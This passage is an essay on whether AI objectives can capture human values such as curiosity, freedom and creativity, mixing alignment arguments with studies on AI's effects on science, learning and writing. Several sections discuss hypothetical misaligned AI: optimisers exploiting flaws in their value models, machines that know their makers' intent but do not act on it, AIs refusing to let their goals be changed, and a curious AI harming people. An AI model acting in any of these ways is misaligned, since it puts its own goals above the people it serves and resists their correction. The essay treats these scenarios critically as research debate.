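A commenter on Grace's post raised another difficulty, that a maximiser would find and exploit "bugs" in its model of human morality. The face comparison concerns a learned model's typical outputs, but an optimiser looks for the highest-scoring option, and an option can score highest because the model has misjudged it. So errors that rarely affect ordinary cases may matter a great deal after a long search.

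It is unclear how hard future systems will search. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists the usual reasons for expecting very capable AI to pursue goals: goal-directed systems are useful to their buyers, training may produce them by accident, and partly goal-directed systems may become more so. None of these reasons shows that a system will push an objective to its limit, where most of the loss in the table occurs.

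Grace also objects that the examples assume an AI that takes over suddenly and keeps its values for ever. If AI becomes a large part of the world's systems while people can still modify it, the outcome depends on whether they correct its errors faster than its influence grows. She notes that the world already contains many optimisers that don't share broad human values, such as corporations and political competition, and that laws and social pressure keep them more or less under control.

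This seems to me the best reason to doubt that leaving out a value must end in disaster, but it is weaker for curiosity and freedom than for most values. People can still complain as easily as before if a system neglects their comfort. But a system that erodes their curiosity and freedom also weakens the information and power to act that Wiener thought control requires.

The fragility argument may also imply too much, because people's values differ from one another's. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering. The two groups have similar brains and read similar blogs, but with unlimited power one might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it. If every small difference in values is fatal, a machine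 that perfectly shared one person's values would be a catastrophe for nearly everyone else. Either the fragility argument overstates the danger, or specifying "human values" includes deciding whose values to specify.

### Have language models solved the problem?

Language models have changed the dispute over premise 2. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett cited GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as evidence that specifying values is easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had suggested.

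One illustration is a wish to get your mother out of a burning building, which a literal-minded genie might grant by throwing her out of it. In 2017, Nate Soares of MIRI used another, the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for fictional AI, and said the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cared about. GPT-4, by contrast, usually did what people meant, and it gave sensible answers when they asked which outcomes were good.

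Barnett distinguishes three things an AI system may do with human values. It may understand them, meaning it can predict what people would approve of. It may provide a usable specification of them, meaning people can ask it how good an outcome is and get a reliable answer. And it may care about them, meaning they guide what it does. He claims only that GPT-4 was on the way to providing a usable specification, at about the level of an ordinary person's judgment.

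According to him, MIRI replies that the third was always the hard part. He quotes a passage from MIRI's 2017 research agenda that uses contraception as an example. People understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but this doesn't put them off contraceptives. Similarly, a machine might know exactly what its makers wanted and have no tendency to do it.

I think Barnett is right about the history. The broom floods the room because of what the objective omits, and he cites several MIRI writings that treat stating the objective as a serious difficulty in its own right. The reply is right that a good specification achieves nothing unless something makes the system act on it. We also can't tell from GPT-4's good answers whether its judgments would stay good under the kind of search that Grace's commenter described, because people mostly asked it about ordinary situations.

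Yudkowsky and Soares have since changed their position on specification somewhat. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they repeat the example of an AI that lacks only a preference for novelty. They add that this outcome isn't plausible, because engineers who could instil every other human value could almost surely stop the machine before they had finished the job. They also accept that nobody needs to list every human desire, because developers could in principle build an AI whose goal was to do what people mean.

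The supplement argues that current training methods can't reliably produce an AI that wants to do what people mean, and that an AI which behaves well 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% good. For example, training might give an AI a drive similar to curiosity. If it had enough power, it might pursue its own strange version of curiosity without being conscious, and keep a population of humans it had edited to suit its tastes. The disagreement is now more about whether a machine will act on human values than whether it can represent them.

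That debate concerns superintelligence, but there is a more mundane obstacle with products already in use. A company can have access to an excellent model of human values and still train its recommender on watch time. A chatbot may be able to explain why a night of regretted viewing was not worth much, but this does not affect how videos are ranked unless someone includes that judgment in the objective.

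### Why freedom and curiosity are harder to specify than comfort

Freedom depends on how a person's circumstances came about, whereas comfort depends mostly on what those circumstances are now. Suppose two women live in similar flats in Lisbon and have similar jobs. One chose the city, and the other is there because a system predicted that she would like it and quietly removed the alternatives. A description of their present circumstances could be the same for both. Curiosity raises a similar problem, because someone who worked out why the moon appears to change shape and someone who read the answer may end up with the same knowledge.

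In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, utility depends only on the state of the world. An objective that scores only present circumstances can't distinguish the two women, however many attributes it includes. A designer could add some history to the state, with an attribute such as "she chose this herself", but a strong optimiser would then try to produce that choice, for example by arranging the options so that she picks the highest-scoring one. Counting options or questions doesn't work either, because a system could offer forty versions of the same thing, and tutoring software could prompt more questions by giving confusing answers.

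Designers tend to include what they can measure, so values that are hard to measure are more likely to be left out. In the recommender example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe advertising revenue as straightforward to measure, diversity and engagement quality as costly, and community well-being as extremely challenging. A user who is cold or frightened will probably complain, but the data will contain no record of a question that nobody thought to ask.

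Even a sympathetic phrase can be satisfied in many ways. The If Anyone Builds It supplement lists several ways an AI could satisfy "free people getting what they want". It could grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It could keep people apart so that they couldn't hurt each other. It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or let people change but steer the changes. The supplement offers these as illustrations, not predictions, and several of them are far-fetched. But human governments have kept people apart for their safety and steered how they change, both in the name of freedom.

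Language models should help here, because people can describe a whole sequence of events to a model and ask whether someone chose freely, which a simple count can't establish. Barnett's standard of ordinary human judgment works for the mother in the burning building, since nearly everyone agrees about her. It is less useful for a parent who helps a child with an essay, because sensible people disagree about when helping becomes writing the essay for the child.

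## Curiosity: exploring as a means and exploring for its own sake

Some form of curiosity seems likely to appear in any capable AI system, even if its makers leave it out of the objective, because a system that never investigated anything wouldn't learn enough to achieve much. Of all the values an objective might omit, curiosity therefore looks the most likely to survive. But the word "curiosity" covers several things, and a capable system may need only one of them.

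In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human curiosity involves much more than the impulse that makes a raccoon investigate a sealed container in somebody's rubbish. People enjoy finding things out, and they endorse that enjoyment. They think knowledge is worth having for its own sake, and they even feel fond of the raccoon.

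The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting, and it involves no feeling. Suppose a woman is about to buy a used car, and one in ten cars like it needs a £2,000 repair. If an inspection would reveal the fault, and she could then buy a sound car for the same price, the inspection is worth £200 to her. She should pay a mechanic £100 to do it, even if she has no interest in how cars work.

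Yudkowsky and Soares think that an optimiser has to work out whether information is worth getting, as a car buyer does, but doesn't need to enjoy finding things out. In their view, people who expect a superintelligence to feel curiosity wrongly assume that a mind must either delight in discovery or never investigate anything.

The hardest case for them is a discovery that nobody could have predicted. If someone notices an odd patch of earth, digs for no good reason and finds treasure, it is difficult to see how a calculation would have told her to dig. They answer that evolution gave people a sense of which oddities are worth investigating, so a strange squawk from the bathroom makes them very curious, but waking up with their hands still attached doesn't. A machine could study past cases of lucky curiosity and work out a policy of always investigating squawks but digging up odd soil only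 when it takes little effort. It might do better than people, who for a long time believed that Thor's anger caused lightning, and whose students often find the real explanation boring.

A machine that investigates things only because doing so is useful wouldn't want to acquire the pleasure of curiosity either. It would see a curiosity pill much as people would see a drug that made opening car doors delightful. People open car doors to get into cars, and someone addicted to the drug might keep opening and closing the door without getting in.

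This is a good argument that a mind can explore well without enjoying it, but a weaker forecast of what developers will build. Yudkowsky and Soares call pure calculation the most likely outcome, not a certain one, and allow that language models may come to pursue useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. One practical reason to expect some of this is that the value of information is hard to calculate when almost anything might turn out to matter, and a built-in taste for novelty is a simpler substitute. The psychologist Emily Liquin, in *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026), notes that roboticists have used "learning progress", the rate at which an agent's predictions improve, to design machines that explore by themselves.

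Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI with a drive to seek novelty might well replace that drive with a more efficient calculation. By their own reasoning, it should do so only if it doesn't value novelty for its own sake. They also argue that a machine that wanted only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wanted happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. A machine that wanted novelty would have the same reason to refuse to replace its drive.

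### When another trial stops paying

Any agent with limited time has to divide it between exploration (trying options whose worth is unknown) and exploitation (repeating the best option found so far). A small example shows what happens when the agent values exploration only for its results.

Suppose that each option gives the same reward every time the agent uses it, and that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across options. The best option found so far gives 0.9. An untried one gives 0.5 on average, so the agent gives up an expected 0.4 this round by trying it. The new option has a one in ten chance of beating 0.9, by an average of 0.05 when it does, so the trial adds an expected 0.005 to each later round. With 100 rounds left, the expected gain is 0.5, which is more than the 0.4 given up, so the agent should try the new option. With only 50 left, the gain is 0.25 and the agent should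 keep using the best option it has found.

More generally, if the best option so far yields m, and m is at least 0.5, trying a new option loses m − 0.5 on average in that round and gains (1 − m)²/2 on average in each later round.

| Best option so far | Cost of one trial | Gain per later round | A trial pays if later rounds exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 15 |
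| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.005 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.00125 | 360 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.00005 | 9,800 |

Exploring becomes less worthwhile as the agent finds better options and has less time left to use them, and once it stops being worthwhile, it never becomes worthwhile again. An agent that follows this rule explores more when it has a longer future, but for a smaller share of its time. If it starts with 1,000 rounds, it tries about 32 options on average, then repeats the best of them for the other 97% of its time. If it starts with a million, it tries about a thousand options, which takes only 0.1% of its time.

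Yudkowsky and Soares describe the same pattern on a larger scale. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to consume tasty cheesecake, has a billion galaxies to work with, and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. For a million years it uses up one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake, never the same one twice. When the expected improvements have become infinitesimal, it switches all at once, turns the remaining galaxies into the tastiest cheesecake it has found, and eats that until the end of time. Their point is that this AI makes no mistake, given what it wants, and that it knows a human would be bored but doesn't care. They don't expect a real AI to want cheesecake.

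Suppose the agent in the small example also receives a novelty bonus, an extra reward each time it tries something new. If the bonus is above 0.4, another trial is worthwhile even in the last round, when no time remains to use the result. The agent then keeps exploring to the end unless it finds something better than 0.9. Such a find can raise the average reward it gives up by trying something new to nearly 0.5, so a bonus of 0.5 keeps it exploring whatever it finds. It collects about 0.5 a round from its options when it could have had 0.9. That would be wasteful for an agent without the bonus, but it serves this agent's goal because exploring is now part of what it is rewarded for.

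The bonus makes novelty a terminal value rather than an instrumental one. Both agents may behave identically for the first thirty rounds, so early behaviour is poor evidence of which kind a developer has built.

### Boredom as something to be grateful for

In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Yudkowsky argues for the value of exploring for its own sake. He ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the most important human qualities. On his account, evolution gave people boredom to make them explore, but they now explore for the sake of exploring. An optimiser without that history would explore only as a means to its goal. He gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It at first thinks hard about better ways to make them, but as the improvements get smaller, it thinks less and manufactures more, using the same method each time.

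He had a specific kind of novelty in mind. Nobody should want to be bored with breathing, or with the habit of changing their beliefs when the evidence changes. People value a steady supply of new things at a level between those two, and he counted something as new only if it had an element that a person could learn and hadn't already learned. Playing the same level of Super Mario Brothers for ever wouldn't count, even if the pixels were a slightly different colour each time.

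This definition is strict enough to help in specifying values. A video feed can show a viewer a new video every fifteen seconds, and a designer who counted unseen videos would conclude that the feed served her curiosity very well. By Yudkowsky's test, many of those videos might be no more novel than the same Mario level in new colours. Measuring what she learned would come closer to what he meant.

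The commenter Tim Tyler thought none of this needed specifying. He argued that almost any goal-directed system will get bored, because getting stuck in a repetitive loop is a common way to fail, and a system that has to do science and build spaceships must avoid doing so. He regarded human boredom as a rough version of what efficient search requires. Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument and warned readers against it.

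Tyler's own example is evidence against his view. He said that a gold-mining machine would never tire of digging holes but would tire of unprofitable scientific research. The agent in the table behaves the same way, dropping exploration once it is no longer useful. A person with the same job would be more likely to tire of the digging.

Tyler's argument is stronger if the world keeps changing. If seams run out and rivals invent new methods, today's best option won't stay the best, so the machine has to keep searching as long as the changes continue. That seems right, and the cheesecake story depends on a world with no more surprises. But the machine would still search only where the changes affected its goal. It would look for new seams but not, say, for a proof about prime numbers. And even if it never stopped exploring, its exploring wouldn't by itself keep people curious.

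The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection in a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, asking whether Yudkowsky had described human boredom or only his own. Hanson said that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that when they do want novelty, such as a new car every year, they want it for status and don't expect to learn anything. Another commenter added that some people have played Mario Kart thousands of times and still love it, so supplying them with ever more complex games would be wasteful.

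Hanson is probably right that appetites for novelty vary a great deal and that many are small, but a small appetite need not be only instrumental. In the small example, an agent with a novelty bonus of 0.05 and a best option of 0.9 makes another trial if more than 70 rounds remain, compared with 80 for an agent with no bonus. The agent with the bonus values novelty for its own sake but settles into a routine almost as early, so a settled life is weak evidence that someone has no taste for discovery.

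His objection does count against building one person's appetite for exploring into a system that serves everybody. A system with an exploration bonus large enough to suit a restless physicist would keep urging a contented bowler to try new things for the rest of his life.

### Elon Musk's curious machine

When Elon Musk launched his AI company xAI in July 2023, he proposed curiosity as a safety measure. According to Fortune (2023), he said the safest AI to build is one that is "maximally curious and truth-seeking". *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that argues against the idea, quotes his reasoning that humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. CMSWire's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* reports that he also compared humanity favourably with all the planets, moons and asteroids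 in the solar system.

Musk has a point that a curious AI would have a reason to keep people around if it knew little about them. But that reason gets weaker as the AI learns more. *In Praise of Boredom* describes aliens who get bored more easily than we do, and who might observe one day of one person's life and then ignore everyone else. An AI that learns quickly could find that eight billion people have a lot in common, or decide that a sample of them and some good records would be enough.

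An AI that finds humans interesting may also still treat them badly. Geneticists find fruit flies fascinating but still breed them in bottles. A machine whose only goal was to discover things would have a reason to test how a city copes without water, and nothing in its goal would count against the harm. The danger of a "maximally" curious AI is that an objective of curiosity alone omits comfort, safety and freedom. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes applies to this objective as much as to watch time.

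The kind of curiosity a machine has also matters. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts people who value truths for the predictions they allow with a child who simply loves dinosaurs. If an AI is curious because knowledge is useful, its interest in people depends on its other goals. If its curiosity is more like the child's, it may not extend to people at all, since loving one subject doesn't make a child care about others. Musk could ask for a machine that is curious about people in particular and also wishes them well, but then most of the safety would come from the good wishes.

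### Exploring on someone else's behalf

An optimising system's own curiosity may matter less to the people who live with it than how it uses their time. The small example shows one way a system can calculate perfectly and still explore too little for the person it serves.

Suppose tutoring software has found a way of practising algebra that suits a pupil well, at 0.9 on the scale above, and her June exam is 50 lessons away. If the objective is her exam marks, the software is right not to risk an untried approach. But the pupil will be learning things for another sixty years, and over that time she would gain from finding out that she understands algebra better through geometry, or that she likes it. The same calculation favours exploring when it covers those sixty years, but the software only counts the lessons before the exam. A company that judges its recommender on this quarter's watch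 time has the same problem.

A designer can in principle lengthen the software's horizon, but the pupil still might not do any of the exploring. If the software tests ten approaches on her and keeps the best, it collects information about how she learns, but she may notice only that the lessons changed.

### What scientists study

Science is a good place to look for such effects, because scientists explore for a living and their papers record what they explored. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They used a language model to identify research that used AI from titles and abstracts, and found 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total. The model's classifications agreed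 well with those of human experts on a sample.

The researchers then had a second model turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. To gauge the range of subjects in a batch of papers, they measured the distance from the batch's centre to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for batches of AI papers than for batches of other papers. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. The AI papers also clustered more tightly around certain problems.

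Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many researchers gather around a popular result but pay little attention to one another. Some probably duplicate each other's work without knowing it.

Meanwhile, individual scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, receive 4.84 times as many citations, and lead a research project 1.37 years sooner. The researchers found almost no connection between where AI use clusters and how topical or well funded a subject is. The amount of available data mattered much more. They worry that questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are scarce, will be neglected. This resembles the cases of the software and the pupil, in that a scientist building a career may sensibly work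 where the data are, and science as a whole then explores less than it should.

According to the paper's summary, AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%". That claim is too strong, because the comparison is between AI papers and other papers, not between science before and after AI. Fewer than one paper in a hundred uses AI, so it can hardly have shrunk the range of science as a whole by that much. Papers that share any method probably cover less ground than papers that don't, and a comparison with research that relies on, say, electron microscopes would help show whether AI is unusual. One finding also points the other way, since the papers that follow up a single AI paper cover 3.46% more ground than those that follow up a non-AI paper.

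Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and that they miss any use of AI that a title or abstract doesn't reveal. Most of the period predates chatbots. The commonest methods in their data include support vector machines, an older technique for sorting things into classes, and they describe their analysis of generative AI as preliminary. The study is decent evidence that AI research has clustered where data are plentiful. It doesn't measure how curious the scientists were, or tell us what they would have studied without AI. (Variety in stories and pictures raises similar problems of measurement, and has its own literature.)

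### Ready answers and further questions

Outside science, the worry is mostly about speed. According to a columnist in the MV Times, the neuroscientist Anne-Laure Le Cunff argued in a New York Times opinion piece that instant answers from chatbots undermine curiosity because they remove the time between asking a question and finding the answer. During that time, people used to come across things they hadn't known to ask about.

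Liquin's experiments offer some evidence against the claim that people feel less curious when answers come easily. She ran three, with 419 people in all. In the first, 82 students read trivia questions and learned that they would have to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see each answer. Before pressing, they rated their curiosity from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.53 for answers that took 15 presses and 3.56 for those that took 60.

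The effort needed to get an answer did not seem to affect how curious people felt, but they did seem to weigh it when deciding whether to pursue the answer. In the second experiment, 86 people could skip the rest of an answer after seeing its first letter. They chose to see 4.9 out of 10 answers when this took few key presses and 4.1 out of 10 when it took many. In the third, another group had to solve a word puzzle to get each answer, and they attempted 9.1 out of 10 easy puzzles and 8.0 out of 10 hard ones.

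If that holds more widely, chatbots should lead people to follow up more of the questions they already have. It may not, because Liquin supplied the questions and no AI was involved. Her participants also gained nothing from the act of pressing a key, whereas someone who looks for an answer in a book may find better questions along the way.

Le Cunff's other claim is about those better questions, and the evidence on it is more worrying, though thin. In *Learning by Chatting?*, Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) asked people to learn about nutrition and meal planning for eight days. They assigned half to use ChatGPT and half to use Google with its AI summaries turned off. Participants kept diaries of how they looked for information, and the researchers coded what each entry described.

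| Behaviour in the diary entry | ChatGPT (98 entries) | Google (140 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Began with a narrow question | 33% | 4% |
| Browsed with no specific need | 9% | 44% |
| Followed up a line of their own | 37% | 28% |
| Chose sources by credibility | 0% | 31% |
| Finished satisfied | 88% | 89% |

ChatGPT users often gave their height and weight and asked what they personally should eat, and the program's memory of earlier chats kept bringing the answers back to them. People using Google were much more likely to start with a general question and wander, which is the closest thing in the table to exploring for its own sake. However, the ChatGPT users pursued their own follow-up questions slightly more often, which fits Liquin's results. Both groups were about equally satisfied, so a company would not have detected a problem by surveying its users.

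The experiment was small. Each group began with 40 people, but only 14 in the ChatGPT group and 21 in the Google group finished. Mittal and colleagues warn that the diary counts indicate where the differences lie but do not measure them. In a final test of nutrition knowledge, the Google group averaged 12.86 and the ChatGPT group 11.62, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Adding links to a chatbot's answers may not restore browsing. Interviewed for PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, a researcher described an experiment in which people received an AI summary with live links to web pages. Once they had the summary, they weren't motivated to dig into the original sources, and they ended up with shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary Google. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants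 were less likely to ask a follow-up question when an answer came with sources or an explanation, and tended to ask one when they doubted or disagreed with what they had read.

That second result, the drop in questions, is a loss only if people would have asked some of the missing questions out of interest. Someone who asks a follow-up question because the first answer was poor would rather have had a good answer to begin with.

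Some children report the opposite of what Le Cunff fears. In *Effects of Gen-AI integrated science reading activity*, primary school pupils used a chatbot called Doubao while reading about science, and five of the seven interviewed said it made them more interested. One had bought another science book. A group interview with seven children, one of whom answered "Me too", can't establish much. Still, a child with no patient adult left to ask may well ask a machine questions she would otherwise have kept to herself, and an experiment on adults learning about meal plans wouldn't detect that.

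Mishra and Henriksen (2025), in *Curiosity Paradox*, suggest a way to reconcile these findings. They distinguish curiosity that drives people to explore from curiosity that only makes them want quick closure, and they question the assumption that making curiosity easier to satisfy will deepen learning. Someone who only wants to know which planet is hottest loses little by getting the answer in three seconds, but someone who would otherwise have spent the afternoon reading about Venus may not do that reading.

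*Curiosity and Metacognition* (2026), a review of research on learning, recommends that AI tutors offer hints and smaller questions instead of immediate answers. It separates established findings from recommendations that still need testing. Hints would suit a pupil who wants to understand why the moon changes shape, but they would frustrate someone who needs to know whether there will be enough moonlight to walk home. Both might type the same question, so the tutor would have to find out whether the person wants to explore the subject for its own sake or needs the answer for something else before deciding how much to say.

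## Creativity: the quality of single works and the variety of all of them

Writing a poem is also a way of exploring, but it produces something that other people can read and judge. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are "new, surprising, and valuable". A page of random letters is new but worthless, and a good recipe for white bread is valuable but not new. A greetings-card verse may have new wording and please the person who gets it, but it won't surprise anyone.

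Boden also distinguished P-creativity from H-creativity. A P-creative idea is new to the person who has it, and an H-creative idea is new in human history, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Margaret Boden*. If a girl notices that 1 + 3 + 5 is a square number and works out why adding the next odd number always gives another square, her idea is P-creative even though the ancient Greeks knew it.

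These definitions concern what someone produces. The activity of making it can matter separately, and so can the variety of what a whole population makes. A man who has to give a speech at his daughter's wedding could spend three evenings remembering things about her and crossing out jokes, or he could ask a chatbot, which might give him a better speech in a minute. If every father in the country asks the chatbot, the average speech may improve, but a guest who goes to six weddings that summer may hear much the same speech six times. The fathers also lose those evenings of writing, which may or may not still be worthwhile once a machine writes better speeches.

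### How ratings narrow what a model writes

A rater who compares a chatbot's answers can judge whether a poem is good, and perhaps whether it surprises her, but she can't tell that the model has written nearly the same poem for ten thousand other people. An objective based on her ratings therefore leaves out variety, just as the objective of the machine that divided up a woman's time left out exploration.

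Developers usually add one restraint. During reinforcement learning they subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a weight, β, times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones. With a small β, the model can move a long way in pursuit of reward. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best the model can do under this penalty:

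new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results have to be scaled to add up to 1. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total, so reward − β × log(new probability / original probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging that condition gives the formula.

Suppose a model writes rhyming poems 60% of the time and free verse 40%. Rhyming poems earn a reward 1 higher, and β is 0.25. The formula multiplies the weight of rhyme by exp(4), or about 54.6, so the ratio of rhyme to free verse goes from 60:40 to about 3,276:40. About 99% of the poems now rhyme.

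| β | Share of rhyming poems | Chance that two poems share a style |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 85% |
| 0.25 | 99% | 98% |

In the Bradley–Terry model, a common way of turning comparisons into rewards, a reward gap of 1 means that a rater would choose the rhyming poem about 73% of the time. Raters would choose free verse in more than a quarter of the comparisons, but it would make up only about 1% of the output.

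*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen et al., 2026) argues that the training objective causes this loss of variety, whichever algorithm is used. (Mode collapse means that a model settles on a few outputs.) The paper proposes rescaling the rewards so that the best policy gives substantial probability to every kind of high-scoring answer, and reports that this improved both variety and performance in language models and in models that design chemicals. If this is right, developers can avoid much of the narrowing and still train for quality, but they have to decide that they want variety.

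### A taste for the typical

In the example, raters did prefer rhyme. But a model's answers can become less varied even when two kinds of answer are equally good, if raters slightly prefer whatever seems familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and connect it with older psychological findings that people like things more when they have encountered them before or can take them in easily.

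They model the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its original probability, where α measures the strength of the bias. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings. Raters had judged the two answers in each pair, which responded to the same request, equally correct, but still tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when they used one original model to measure typicality, and 0.65 when they used another.

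When two answers are equally good, the formula raises their original probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. If α is 0.57 and β is 0.25, the power is 3.28, and a 60:40 split between equally good styles becomes about 79:21. The raters' bias behind this shift is small, since they would choose the more common style only 56% of the time. These figures are illustrative, because the right β depends on how a developer scales the rewards.

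A good answer is clear as well as correct. A typical answer may be clearer, and in that case raters who prefer it aren't biased. The ratings also covered general helpfulness, and people may rate an odd story more highly than odd instructions for unblocking a sink.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems written by one large model, Tulu 3, at successive stages of training. The original model scored 45.4% on their scale. It scored 20.8% after developers fine-tuned it on example answers, which teaches a model to follow instructions, and 10.8% after they trained it on raters' preferences between answers. About 70% of the fall came from fine-tuning on examples, so typicality bias in the raters' comparisons can't explain that part. Fine-tuning doesn't always reduce variety, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it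 can leave a model's answers either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the examples.

Some of the lost variety wasn't worth having. A model's answers before post-training vary partly because many of them are bad, and by Boden's definition a bad poem isn't creative however unusual it is. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that quality clearly improved as variety fell. On WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, scores rose from −2.0 for the original model to 6.1 for the version trained to follow instructions. Another language model gave the scores, though, and it may also favour typical text.

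The same paper reports that how much variety a model loses depends on the type of reward. When researchers trained the original model by reinforcement learning alone, rewarding it for following instructions preserved 99% of its variety on average, while rewarding it for correct code preserved 88%. Many different texts can satisfy an instruction to write three paragraphs, but far fewer programs pass a given test. The models trained this way performed much worse than the fully trained ones, so this method sacrifices performance to keep variety.

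### Asking for five jokes

Zhang and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no training, which they call verbalized sampling. Instead of asking for a joke about coffee, the user asks for five, along with the probability of each. The researchers reason that a narrowed model answers a request for one joke with its most typical joke, but answers a request for a range of jokes with a typical range, which is much closer to what it learned from its original training text.

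One test used stories that began with the words "Without a goodbye". In all three of the paper's examples of ordinary prompting, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. With verbalized sampling, one story is about an email from a friend who has moved to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied on the researchers' automatic measure. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

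| | One at a time | Five at once | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for five, and asking for probabilities added very little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that, on simple questions with many right answers, verbalized sampling was no better than asking for a long list without probabilities, and sometimes worse. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers and verbalized sampling covered 87%.

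Whichever wording works best, these results suggest that trained models can still produce a good deal of variety that ordinary requests don't bring out. That is encouraging, but a bride's father will probably ask for only one speech. Even if he asks for five, he has to choose one. If most fathers share the raters' preference for typical text, they will choose similar speeches, and much of the variety will be lost again.

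### Stories written with help

A narrow model doesn't necessarily make its users' work narrow, since people can ignore or change its suggestions. In the best-known early test, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories, some alone and others with ideas from a language model. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-assisted stories were also more like one another than the stories people wrote alone.

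Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for herself but the group ends up worse off. A writer who accepts an idea gets a better story, but readers get a narrower range of stories, and no single reader or writer has much reason to notice.

The rise in similarity was small. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) gives the original figures for the 293 writers. Stories by people working alone scored about 90.0 for similarity to others in their group. Access to one AI idea added 0.87, and access to five added 0.72. The number of AI ideas a writer had access to (none, one or five) accounted for only about 4% of the variation in similarity between stories. The effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, but a reader with a few stories from each group might struggle to tell them apart.

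In *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled 28 studies with a total of 8,214 participants. They express each effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups.

| Comparison | Effect (g) | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity of AI against people | −0.05 (not significant) | 100 |
| Creativity of people with AI against people alone | +0.27 | 21 |
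| Variety of ideas from people with AI against people alone | −0.86 | 6 |

In these studies, the benefit was largest for laypeople, at 0.65, and close to zero for academics and business people.

The loss of variety looks much bigger than the gain in quality, but there is much less evidence for it. The six effects come from four studies, one of which is Doshi and Hauser's own, so the result partly repeats their finding. Another study compared stories by humans with stories by 60 language models, and seems to measure the effect of replacing writers rather than helping them. Holzner and colleagues still found a clear loss when they left out any single result. Their search for studies ended in May 2025, and they warn that the finding may not extend beyond GPT-4 and text.

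Very little of this research concerns the act of creating. One exception in the same collection is an experiment with 266 people, which found that AI improved their performance in creative writing but diminished their experience of it. A company that tested only the finished stories would not have detected the diminished experience.

### Do all the models write alike?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that chatbots differ enough for people to restore much variety by using several of them. The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from every model they tested, reporting 25 models in detail. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were.

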